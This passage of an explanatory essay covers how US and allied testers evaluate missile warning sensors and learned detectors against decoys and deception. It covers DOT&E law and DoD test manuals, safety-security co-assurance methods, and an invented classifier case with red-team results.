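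These sensors are becoming part of a much larger national missile shield, which President Trump ordered work on in January 2025 and the government later renamed Golden Dome. According to Moric's *Dome of Delusion* (2025), it is meant to stop missiles from major powers as well as smaller states. In May 2025 Trump put the cost at $175 billion and promised that the system would be operational before his term ended (Science News, *Trump's 'Golden Dome' plan has a major obstacle*). DOT&E describes the work in the 2025 financial year as initial planning and development.

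Golden Dome's wider aim makes the decoy problem harder. GMD's tests used simple decoys partly because officials expected simple missiles from states such as North Korea. China's forces have been developing decoys, chaff and jamming to defeat American defences, according to a Pentagon assessment quoted by the American Physical Society. *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk at a meeting of the society in April 2026, described the plan as an important departure from the policy of defending against a few missiles, and said GMD had yet to demonstrate reliable defence even against that smaller threat.

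Golden Dome is also meant to include interceptors in space. These could avoid the problem of midcourse decoys by striking a missile while its engines are still burning, before it releases them, but they would have only three to five minutes to hit it.

The success rate of Israel's Iron Dome doesn't show how well a defense would handle balloon decoys in space. The rockets it intercepts stay within the atmosphere, where air resistance quickly separates a light decoy from a heavy rocket. Supporters of the Golden Dome plan sometimes point to Iron Dome, which by Israeli accounts destroys some 80% to 90% of the short-range rockets it engages. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Golden Dome* argues that neither this record nor the interception of Iranian ballistic missiles is evidence that the plan will work.

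## How is a military sensor tested against a realistic threat?

The planners of America's missile defence programme chose the decoy balloons that their own interceptors had to ignore in tests. US law gives the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an official outside each weapon programme, a say in such choices. Developmental tests come first and show the builders whether a design works. Ordinary military crews then use the equipment in operational tests as they would in a war.

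### What the law requires

The powers of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation come mainly from Title 10 of the US Code, which covers the armed forces. Under section 139, the president nominates the director and the Senate confirms the choice. The section defines an operational test as a field test "under realistic combat conditions" by typical military users.

Section 4171 bars a major weapon programme from moving beyond a small first production run until it has completed initial operational testing, which cannot begin until the director has approved the plan. After the tests, the director tells Congress whether they were adequate and whether the weapon is effective and suitable for combat. An assessment based only on computer models, simulation or design documents does not count as an operational test for this purpose.

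The Department of Defense (DoD), now also called the Department of War, rewrote its procedures for these laws on 9 December 2024. The main document, Instruction 5000.98 (DoD, 2024), requires testers to use the latest intelligence and to work in "contested, congested, and constrained" environments. In a contested environment, an opponent interferes with the equipment. In a congested one, other transmitters crowd the radio spectrum, and in a constrained one, rules or tactics limit when the equipment may transmit. The instruction also applies to secret programmes and to the missile defence system.

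| Stage | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | A test team that includes an intelligence representative | Work out which functions the mission depends on and what could threaten them |
| Threat | Intelligence agencies | Describe the opponent's weapons and tactics and validate models of them |
| Stand-ins | Test organisations | Accredit targets, simulators and computer models for a stated use |
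| Approval | DOT&E | Review the plan, which must arrive at least 30 days before the test |
| Test | Trained military crews | Use production-standard equipment against the threats in the plan |
| Report | The test agency and DOT&E, separately | Analyse the results; DOT&E reports to the defence secretary and Congress |

DOT&E does this for the programmes on its oversight list, which includes the most expensive ones and others that it considers important. Contractors may do only the jobs they would do if the equipment were in service, so a manufacturer's best engineers cannot step in to keep it working during the test.

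### Turning intelligence into a target

Unless the United States has obtained a foreign weapon, its testers need a stand-in, such as a lamp that imitates the exhaust of a foreign missile. Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024) sets out the checks that such a stand-in must pass. Verification shows that the lamp matches its designers' specification. Validation shows how closely its light resembles the real exhaust, given what the test is for. Accreditation is an official certificate that the lamp is acceptable for a specific purpose. A lamp accredited for testing a helicopter's sensor at 2 km would need a new accreditation to test a satellite.

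The director of the Defense Intelligence Agency has the final word on whether a simulation represents foreign forces accurately, and the test organisations accredit it, so the engineers who built the sensor do not decide whether the simulated threat is good enough. Under Manual 5000.102 on simulation in operational tests (DoD, 2024), the test organisations cannot accredit a model until verification and validation are complete for the conditions in which they will use it.

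Testers can only validate the lamp against what the intelligence agencies know. If the opponent has a new missile with a much dimmer exhaust, the lamp may accurately imitate the wrong missile. In air that absorbed no light, the brightness a sensor receives would fall with the square of the distance, so it would detect a missile a quarter as bright at half the range. For a missile flying at 600 metres per second, a detection range of 2 km instead of 4 km cuts the warning time from 6.7 seconds to 3.3. DoD partly allows for this gap in knowledge by telling analysts to consider families of threats when they lack details of a particular weapon.

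Building a realistic simulated threat can also delay testing. Initial operational testing of the F-35 fighter began in December 2018, but American test ranges could not reproduce the dense air defences the aircraft would face in a major war. Pilots had to fly 64 of the test missions in a simulator, the Joint Simulation Environment, which the Navy first had to finish and accredit. They completed those missions in September 2023.

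### What the 2024 rules require on deception

Manual 5000.99 covers survivability, meaning how well a system avoids, withstands and recovers from an attack, including an electronic one. In it, DoD (2024) tells operational testers to represent an opponent's "most likely and most dangerous validated courses of action". This includes the worst case, but only among the actions that intelligence agencies are prepared to confirm.

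In cooperative tests, specialists look for weaknesses with the owner's help. In adversarial tests, they act as the enemy while a military unit tries to carry out its mission. For electronic attack, testers must report how long the crew or equipment takes to switch on the correct protection, how strong jamming must be to do harm, and how well the protection works against a wide variety of techniques. They must also assess how quickly the armed forces can update threat libraries.

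Safety regulations restrict how realistic these tests can be. A test team may have to limit its jamming to avoid disturbing civil electronics. DoD's example is GPS jamming that would degrade navigation on nearby airliners. The team has to record such limits and their likely effect on the results in its plan.

Manual 5000.101 (DoD, 2024) covers systems that use AI. Survivability testing of these systems must "include counter-AI techniques, data poisoning, interrogation, evasion, and extraction". Testers must also consider the "expanded attack surface with respect to the data, model, and sensing capabilities". The manual defines evasion as "a deliberate attempt to manipulate or deceive AI systems". This definition is not limited to small changes or to inputs that arrive through a network, so it covers a decoy or a false echo more clearly than any of the civil standards for machine learning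 does.

The requirement sets no maximum success rate for the attacks, so each programme decides how much deception is acceptable. The manual concentrates on supervised learning and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test methods for them mature. When testers examine an AI model by itself, rather than the whole system, they "may" measure its performance under adversarial attack but do not have to.

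It is also unclear whether the survivability requirement applies to a warning network. Instruction 5000.98 applies this kind of testing to systems critical to military operations that can "degrade, disable, deceive, or destroy forces or missions". A warning satellite does none of these in the ordinary sense. A programme manager could argue that the satellite is exempt, while DOT&E could reply that the survivability manual lists deception as a subject of testing for military systems generally. The instruction also refers AI testers to Manual 5000.97, which is probably an error, since the AI manual is 5000.101.

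Developers train a model on one set of data, adjust it with a second and share a third with the testers. The testers keep a fourth set secret so that developers can't tune the model to pass. This set must include scenes unlike those in training and allow for false or erroneous inputs, and it should grow over time.

A secret test set contains only scenes that someone chose in advance, so it cannot measure what an opponent might find by searching. DoD gives its cyber testers "freedom of exploration" and lets electronic warfare testers build a representative radio environment, but the AI manual includes no similar freedom for testers who attack a learned detector.

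Testing continues after equipment enters service. DoD expects further tests when an opponent's methods change, and more of them for systems that use AI. Each programme must decide what will trigger a new evaluation, such as the passage of time or a change in the mission.

The instruction still appeared to be in force in spring 2026. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from DAU, the Pentagon's school for weapons buyers, lists it with its original date and shows no replacement in entries up to 8 April 2026. However, in January 2026 the Pentagon replaced its process for writing the military requirements that test teams plan around.

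Recent guidance mostly concerns developmental testing. A guidebook on AI systems appeared in February 2025. In September, DoD (2025) published another on autonomous systems, which recommends adversarial testing during development. Jamison (2026) reports in *War Department Issues Cyber Developmental Test & Evaluation Manual* that a new manual covers developmental testing against cyberattack. Weaknesses found at that stage are cheaper to fix, though the programme itself usually runs the tests.

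### Warning receivers that release flares

Airborne missile warning receivers have a narrower task than the satellites and radars that warn of a missile attack on a country, but testers can fire real missiles at them. A receiver on a helicopter or transport aircraft looks for the exhaust of an approaching missile and can release flares automatically. DoD says a survivability test plan should cover equipment including missile warning sensors and flares.

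Designers have to choose between ultraviolet and infrared light. The US Army's Common Missile Warning System uses ultraviolet sensors. Ozone high in the atmosphere absorbs sunlight at the shortest ultraviolet wavelengths, so near the ground a missile's exhaust stands out against a dark background. Welding arcs and some other artificial sources can still look like missile exhaust, and the exhaust disappears when the missile's motor burns out. Infrared sensors can detect a missile at longer range and may still see its hot body after burnout, but they must distinguish it from sunlight, fires and warm ground.

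To measure missed detections, testers fire missiles at an unmanned target, or at a target hanging from a cable between two mountains at White Sands in New Mexico. They also point lamps that imitate missile exhaust at crewed aircraft. To measure false alarms, crews fly for many hours over cities, industrial sites and battlefields with the receiver switched on.

Measuring either the detection rate or the false alarm rate takes a lot of testing. If a receiver detects all 20 missiles in a test, the testers can be 95% confident only that it misses no more than about 14% of such missiles. If it must give fewer than one false alarm in 100 flight hours, crews need to fly about 300 hours without one to show that with the same confidence. Testers can run more detection trials with lamps, which cost far less per trial than missiles, provided that the lamps resemble a missile closely enough.

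One published case is the F-35's Distributed Aperture System, a set of six infrared cameras around the aircraft that, among other functions, warns the pilot of missiles. During development, test crews released flares from the aircraft itself and from others in its formation. DOT&E reported in the mid-2010s that the system had a high false alarm rate because it could not tell the aircraft's own flares from threatening missiles. DOT&E judged the warning function ineffective at that stage and thought it made pilots less aware of their surroundings.

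The cause was a systematic fault in the software, and nobody was trying to deceive the cameras. The test exposed the fault only because the crews used flares, as they would in combat. The system could have performed well in a test with missiles but no flares. If a receiver with this fault released flares automatically, each release could set off the next false alarm, and an opponent could exploit the fault to empty the dispenser.

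DOT&E's public summary gave no false alarm rate and no number of missed missiles. Such figures, and the distances at which a receiver detects particular missiles, are normally classified because an opponent could use them to choose a weapon or plan an ambush. The public can therefore learn how a receiver failed but cannot calculate how much it later improved.

### Testing a warning system without an attack

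The United States cannot test its missile warning satellites and radars against a real salvo of nuclear missiles. Even an imitation would be dangerous because other countries' sensors would also detect it, and in 1995 a single Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other before launching long-range ballistic missiles, which makes American test launches safer but less surprising to the American crews who watch them.

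Evidence therefore comes from several partial sources:

| Source | What it tests | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign launches | The real sensor on real exhaust, without warning | Large attacks on the United States, and whatever the launching state chooses to hide |
| American test launches | The sensor and radar on a known missile at a known time | An opponent's missiles and countermeasures |
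| Exercises | Crews, communications and procedures | The sensor itself, since simulated tracks replace its reports |
| Computer simulation | Large attacks and decoys | Anything missing from the model of the opponent |

Foreign launches are frequent, and each one tests whether the satellite can detect a launch. However, a launch that every sensor missed does not appear in the records.

Analysts can estimate the number of misses by comparing independent sources, a method that biologists use to count fish. Suppose that in one year satellites report 180 launches, other intelligence sources report 150, and 135 appear on both lists. The satellites detected 135 of the 150 launches known from other sources, or 90%. If they detected the same share of all launches, the true total was 180 / 0.9, or 200. The two lists together contain 195 launches, so both missed about five.

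Like dual phenomenology, the estimate depends on the sources being independent. If a state hid 20 more launches from both the satellites and the other sources, neither list would change and the analysts would still calculate 200. The method measures natural misses but gives almost no information about successful concealment.

Exercises test the people who would have to act on a warning. They can also put simulated data on live displays, as happened at NORAD in 1979. NORAD's separate test centre reduced that risk but made exercises somewhat less realistic, because a crew there knows that the missiles on its screens are not real. For survivability tests, DoD asks how much the defenders knew in advance. This matters even more for a watch crew trained to think that a surprise attack is unlikely.

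Testers have to simulate a nuclear attack because it is too large and too dangerous to stage. DoD allows accredited simulation in such cases, but testers have no real attack to validate the model against. They can check its parts, such as the brightness of one type of missile, the time a message takes to arrive and the rate at which operators process tracks. They cannot check directly whether the parts behave the same way when hundreds of missiles appear at once.

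Engineers could test a sensor against deception in several ways without staging an attack. They could add a simulated false plume to a recording from a real satellite and run it through the detection software, which would test a learned detector realistically without risking alarm abroad. They could also set up a controlled heat source on American territory and see whether the satellites report a launch, which would test the optics as well. A separate team could design the false plumes and keep them from the developers, as the AI manual requires for test data in general.

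Official accounts of warning sensors do not show whether anyone tests them against a realistic threat. The published result for the new Alaskan radar, for example, covers only tracking. Agencies have good reason to keep results on deception secret, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a sensor was tested well or not at all, and Congress has to rely on officials who can see the results.

### A smaller test office

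In May 2025 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 service members and one senior leader, about half its previous staff of 94, and to stop using support contractors. He wrote in a memorandum that a review had found redundant functions that the law did not require and that slowed the delivery of weapons. He put the saving at more than $300 million a year.

Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision "reckless and damaging" to oversight. He argued that such a small staff might be unable to supervise critical programmes.

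The cut did not end operational testing, because the services still have their own agencies to plan and run the tests. That supports Hegseth's argument about duplication. But each agency belongs to the service that wants the weapon, while DOT&E gives Congress a separate analysis from an official outside that service. The disputed 1997 flight test of TRW's software shows why a buyer's account of a test may need an independent check. DOT&E's legal duties did not change, so its remaining staff must still review test plans and judge whether tests are adequate. That work takes specialists in areas such as electronic warfare, statistics and machine learning.

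In its annual report for the 2024 financial year, the last before the cut, DOT&E named improving survivability in a contested environment as one of its main goals. It wrote that digital models "must be coupled with live data collection" to keep them realistic. That year it also worked with developers of autonomous vessels to find out what test facilities they needed. In the following year's report, the smaller office still warned that missile targets lag behind the threat.

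### NATO and Britain

NATO countries share some of the cost of testing against realistic threats. In a series of trials called EMBOW, aircraft from several members fly past heat-seeking missile seekers on the ground and release flares, while instruments record whether each seeker follows the aircraft or the flare. The missiles are not launched, so crews can repeat a manoeuvre many times and compare different flares against the same seeker. The trials test the flares more directly than the warning receivers, and the participating governments share detailed results only among themselves.

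Britain has no legal equivalent of DOT&E. Its Ministry of Defence arranges its own trials, and the National Audit Office, which reports to Parliament, examines some programmes, mainly for cost, delay and management. In 2022 the audit office described how noise and vibration had disrupted trials of the Ajax armoured vehicle, but only after soldiers had reported injuries. A sensor's vulnerability to decoys is less likely to come to light this way, because it injures nobody in a trial without decoys.

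## How could safety and deception be assured together?

A warning agency's safety engineers may measure how often a sensor raises natural false alarms, while a red team, testers who act as the opponent, measures how often deceptions succeed. Someone then has to combine the two results and decide whether to rely on the sensor. Engineers in civil industry face a similar task with machinery that can malfunction or be hacked, and they have proposed several methods. Nearly all of their published experience concerns network intrusion, so applying it to deceived sensors is an extrapolation.

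### Separate teams that exchange results

In "independent co-assurance", safety and security specialists keep their own methods but exchange specified information at agreed synchronisation points. Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, argue that industry has not widely adopted any unified method because such methods ignore how differently the two groups work. Johnson, Gheraibia and Kelly (2020), in *Independent Co-Assurance using the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF)*, linked 27 software design requirements from IEC 61508 to 21 requirements from Common Criteria, a standard for evaluating secure products. This exercise on documents is evidence that engineers can draw such links, but it did not test whether the links prevent accidents.

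VTT, Finland's state research centre, made a similar recommendation for factory machinery. *Risk assessment of machinery system with respect to safety and cyber-security* (Malm, Ahonen and Välisalo, 2018) found "only few mutual effects" between safety and security risks. It recommends analysing them separately, because in a single analysis engineers would have to ask how an attacker might exploit every possible relay failure, usually without finding anything useful. Any security problem that could affect safety would go to the safety team, which would also check that the countermeasure cannot block a safety function.

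The finding about mutual effects does not carry over to a learned detector. A relay and a password have little to do with each other, but a detector's weights and threshold determine both its natural errors and how easily an opponent can fool it. If the safety team lowers the threshold to catch more launches, the red team's results no longer apply. Separate teams could still work if they treated every change to the threshold or weights as a synchronisation point.

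### One merged analysis

A fault tree is a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An attack tree does the same for an attacker's steps, and an attack-fault tree joins the two. Fault trees and attack trees combine probabilities differently. Suppose either of two events could put a false track on a display, with probabilities of 20% and 30%. If they are independent accidents, at least one happens 44% of the time (0.2 + 0.3 − 0.06). If they are attack methods, an attacker with one attempt will choose the better one, so the probability of a false track is 30%.

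*Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) compared 14 methods for analysing safety and security together, half of which combine fault trees with attack trees. Its example was a locked door, which keeps burglars out but can trap people in a fire. None of the methods added new ways to represent such conflicts, and nobody had tried them on a large case.

*Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (Pekaric, Groner and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent tool that builds the trees largely automatically. The tool analysed a small drone's software in about 15 minutes, matching it against a public database of known vulnerabilities. Six of the seven experts at the team's workshop considered the approach relevant, but only one rated it applicable overall, and the rest were neutral. The tool estimates the chance of an attack from a public score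 of how likely hackers are to exploit a published vulnerability. A false rocket plume has no entry in the vulnerability database, so somebody would have to add it by hand. One expert pointed out that only the sensors remain exposed to attack in a closed system, and a well-isolated missile warning network is such a system.

Another way to merge the analyses is to add attackers to an existing safety process. In *A Systematic Way to Incorporate Security in Safety Analysis*, Lisova, Čaušević and colleagues did this for a single hazard, a car that accelerates without the driver's command. Under the car industry's safety standard, an accidental fault of this kind rated B on a scale from A to D, because the driver could easily brake or turn off the engine. An attacker might disable the brakes first, which raised the rating to D and cut the permitted failure rate tenfold. However, the team acknowledges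 that a lower hardware failure rate does not help against deliberate faults.

There are two main arguments against merging safety and security analysis. Johnson and colleagues think that a single risk figure hides differences between the two. A backup component, for example, usually improves safety but gives an attacker another target. Merging may also dilute expertise. Johnson and Kelly note that security specialists are scarce, and that engineers from one field can be overconfident about the other. Supporters can reply that separate teams may miss combinations, such as an attacker who waits for a part to fail. A shared diagram could reveal those combinations without forcing both teams to agree on one number.

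### Hazard analysis extended to attackers

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, starts from the decisions that control a system rather than from parts that might break. In a warning centre, one such decision is whether to report an attack. Analysts would first list the dangerous mistakes: reporting an attack that is not happening, failing to report a real one or reporting it too late. They would then ask what could lead staff to make each mistake. STPA's security version, STPA-Sec, adds deliberate causes. For example, a sensor might have accurately measured a decoy. STPA can include this cause more naturally than a fault tree or a list of network threats can, because it involves no broken part and no intruder.

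In the nearest precedent, *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment*, Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) applied this kind of analysis to the American missile defence system. They were assessing safety, so their work is evidence that the method can handle a system of that size but not that it finds deceptions. Johnson and Kelly cite a trial of STPA-Sec on a car system, in which the method was most useful at the concept stage and insufficient on its own. The method produces scenarios to investigate, but a red team still has to find out how often each one would succeed.

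### Safety arguments that include attackers

An assurance case is a structured argument that links a claim, such as "this detector is safe to use", to the evidence for it. According to *Not All Anquan Is the Same* (2026), Britain's National Protective Security Authority considers a safety case incomplete if it ignores security, because a security weakness can invalidate a safety argument. Dual phenomenology, for example, relies on the claim that errors are independent, which is false when one opponent supplies both signals. *Security Engineering for ISO 21434* (2020) warns that safety cases often contain unstated assumptions about independent channels, and that engineers often collect no evidence for them.

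There is more evidence of interest in security assurance cases than of their effects. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) reports a workshop and interviews at a car company about how staff would use them. It does not measure whether using them made cars harder to attack.

### An invented classifier

In this invented example, a regional warning centre wants to use a learned classifier that reads infrared satellite data. Safety and security teams work separately but contribute to one assurance case. The centre issues a confirmed warning only if a radar agrees with the classifier. Because an opponent could then hide an attack by defeating either one, the centre also shows officers unconfirmed infrared reports, marked as low-confidence alerts.

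The safety team runs the classifier on 300,000 recorded harmless events, three years' worth, and gets no false alarms. With 95% confidence, its false alarm rate is no more than about one in 100,000 events, or one a year. The radar wrongly confirms one harmless event in 1,000. If the natural errors of the two systems are independent, a confirmed false warning should happen no more than once in 1,000 years. The classifier also misses eight of 400 recorded launches, or 2%.

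The security team describes an attacker for each of the five routes of deception:

| Route | Stated attacker | Test evidence | What rests on judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | State hackers with a stolen maintenance laptop but no signing key | Testers spent four weeks trying to insert a track and failed | Real hackers are no better than the testers, and the key is safe |
| Radiated false signal | A state with a transmitter in the radar's view | In a simulator, three of six false echoes passed | The simulator behaves like the real radar |
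| Misleading real object | A state that can imitate a plume or fire an unarmed rocket | The classifier accepted two of 30 false plumes; nobody tested a rocket | Intelligence could reveal that a rocket is unarmed |
| Pattern aimed at the learned detector | A state with a substitute network but no copy of the classifier | The classifier accepted four of 30 patterns | No copy has leaked |
| Corrupted training data | A state that stages missile tests but cannot alter the archive | Engineers retrained without each country's recordings in turn and saw little change | Wartime launches will resemble the recorded tests |

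The classifier accepted six of the red team's 60 false plumes and patterns. For each of the six, the team sent the radar a matching echo, and the radar accepted three. Three of the 60 deceptions, or 5%, therefore got past both sensors. Multiplying the classifier's 10% acceptance rate by the radar's natural error rate would have predicted one in 10,000. At a 5% success rate, one attempt every 50 years would add as much risk as the likely maximum from natural causes.

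The agency allows at most a 10% chance that an attempt by these attackers produces a confirmed false warning. Three successes in 60 trials is a rate of 5%, but the true rate could be as high as about 12% at the same 95% confidence, so the teams cannot yet claim to meet the limit. Six successes in 120 trials would lower that upper bound to just below 10%.

Even then, 5% would be an average, and an opponent who knew which three deceptions had worked would use one of those. The teams therefore have to fix those weaknesses and test again. Their claim holds only while opponents lack a copy of the classifier to practise on.

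Analysts estimate that an opponent would have to spend $2 million to imitate a plume, and $50 million to also produce the matching radar track needed to pass the cross-check. These figures are judgements. They are a reason to worry less about a terrorist group, but not about a major power, which could easily afford the attempt.

The centre also agrees in advance to withdraw the classifier if it raises four false alarms within a year, if a copy leaks, or if a new technique exceeds the 10% limit. At a natural rate of one false alarm a year, four or more would occur in only about 2% of years. The centre does not wait to learn the cause before withdrawing it. *Integrating Functional Safety and Cybersecurity* (2025), a white paper from the British standards body BSI, explains that faults and attacks can produce the same symptoms and recommends investigating both possibilities in parallel.

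An opponent could exploit this rule by staging four cheap false alarms to get the classifier withdrawn. The centre can limit the benefit by keeping a conventional program ready to replace it and measuring that program's errors too. If the conventional program misses 6% of launches, the switch raises the miss rate by four percentage points. The centre can weigh that increase in advance against the danger of keeping a classifier that someone has learned to fool.

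### Frozen designs and changing countermeasures

According to BSI, safety and security are in basic conflict because engineers can vouch for a safety system only while it stays the same, but software has to change to remain secure. Johnson and Kelly add that several major security patches can appear during a single joint analysis of the two. Sensors may face the same pressure to change, as Excalibur shells did when Russian forces adapted their jamming.

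One response is to freeze the safety system and surround it with protection that can change. BSI doubts that this works, because security also restricts how engineers design the safety system. To guard a sensor against deception, the protection would have to recognise false scenes, which the detector itself is meant to do.

A better response is to agree in advance which changes engineers may make. The US Food and Drug Administration already lets makers of AI-enabled medical devices seek advance approval for specified changes. In the invented example, developers could retrain the classifier on new recordings and put it into service within two weeks if it passed every test. A change to its inputs or basic design would reopen the whole case. At 20 events a second, replaying the 300,000 harmless events would take about four hours, so the schedule would depend mainly on the new red-team trials.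 Each version would still start without a service record. Replayed recordings can replace only part of that record, because they cannot include events that nobody has seen yet.

Leveson would advise against using such a classifier at all. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2020), she argues that past false alarms in nuclear command systems caused no losses mostly because the engineering was very conservative, and she urges designers to resist new and untrustworthy techniques. This is a strong argument against letting the classifier trigger a response, but a weaker one against using it to draw officers' attention to events, especially if the older program runs beside it. Keeping an old design also gives opponents more time to study it.

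### Fewer successful fakes, more missed launches

Training the classifier to resist deception may make it miss more launches. Suppose a version trained this way accepts two of 60 deceptions instead of six but misses 16 of 400 launches instead of eight. In a region with 200 launches a year, it would miss about eight instead of four.

The harm from extra misses depends on the kind of attack. If misses are independent, a detector that misses 4% of launches will report at least eight missiles in a salvo of ten about 99% of the time, which is enough to warn of the salvo. The extra misses matter more when a single missile is coming. They would also matter more if the missed launches shared a feature, because an opponent could give that feature to every missile in a salvo.

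The centre could run both versions. The sensitive one would send low-confidence alerts to officers, and only the hardened one would count towards a confirmed warning. This would preserve most of the sensitivity, but officers would have to examine more alerts, and an opponent could flood them with fakes. The red team should therefore attack the two versions together.

### Secret tests and outside review

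Johnson and Kelly warn that a transparent safety argument can give an attacker a "clear blueprint" of a system's weaknesses. The invented case would be especially useful to an opponent because it identifies the deceptions that worked.

But keeping the case secret could also hide poor work. The scientists who reviewed TRW's software, for example, started from data that the contractors had already processed. The agency could give independent reviewers with security clearances the raw recordings and let them choose some of the trials. It could publish the claims, the number of trials and the reviewers' names, but keep the deceptions and success rates secret. Before testing, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint, a short code calculated from the secret test file. If officials later declassified the file, anyone could check that it was the original.

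This arrangement would not fully satisfy an outside critic. Few people have both the clearance and the expertise, and many of them have worked for the agencies or companies they would be reviewing. The public would learn that a review took place but not how good it was.

### What a human check adds

An officer who reviews a warning can reject a false one only if they have information that the opponent does not control and enough time to use it. BSI says engineers should question the assumption that an operator will have the time and knowledge to respond to an alarm. It adds that an attack can set off many alarms at once, which hides the important ones.

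In the invented case, suppose officers who can consult an independent source reject four out of five false warnings that have passed both sensors. The success rate of deceptions then falls from 5% to 1%. If the officers see only the classifier's score and the radar's agreement, they have no reason to reject any, and the rate stays at 5%. The rate also stays at 5% if they have two minutes to decide and a call to the independent source takes three.

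An officer's experience can serve as information independent of the sensors, as it did for Petrov in 1983. But an opponent who knew what officers expected an attack to look like could imitate it, or make a real attack look like something they usually dismiss.

The agency can measure this safeguard by showing officers the red team's deceptions in exercises, on equipment separate from the live displays. The officers should see the raw evidence before the classifier's score, so that the score does not influence their first judgement. The exercises also need recordings of real launches, because officers who learn to reject fakes may start rejecting genuine warnings.
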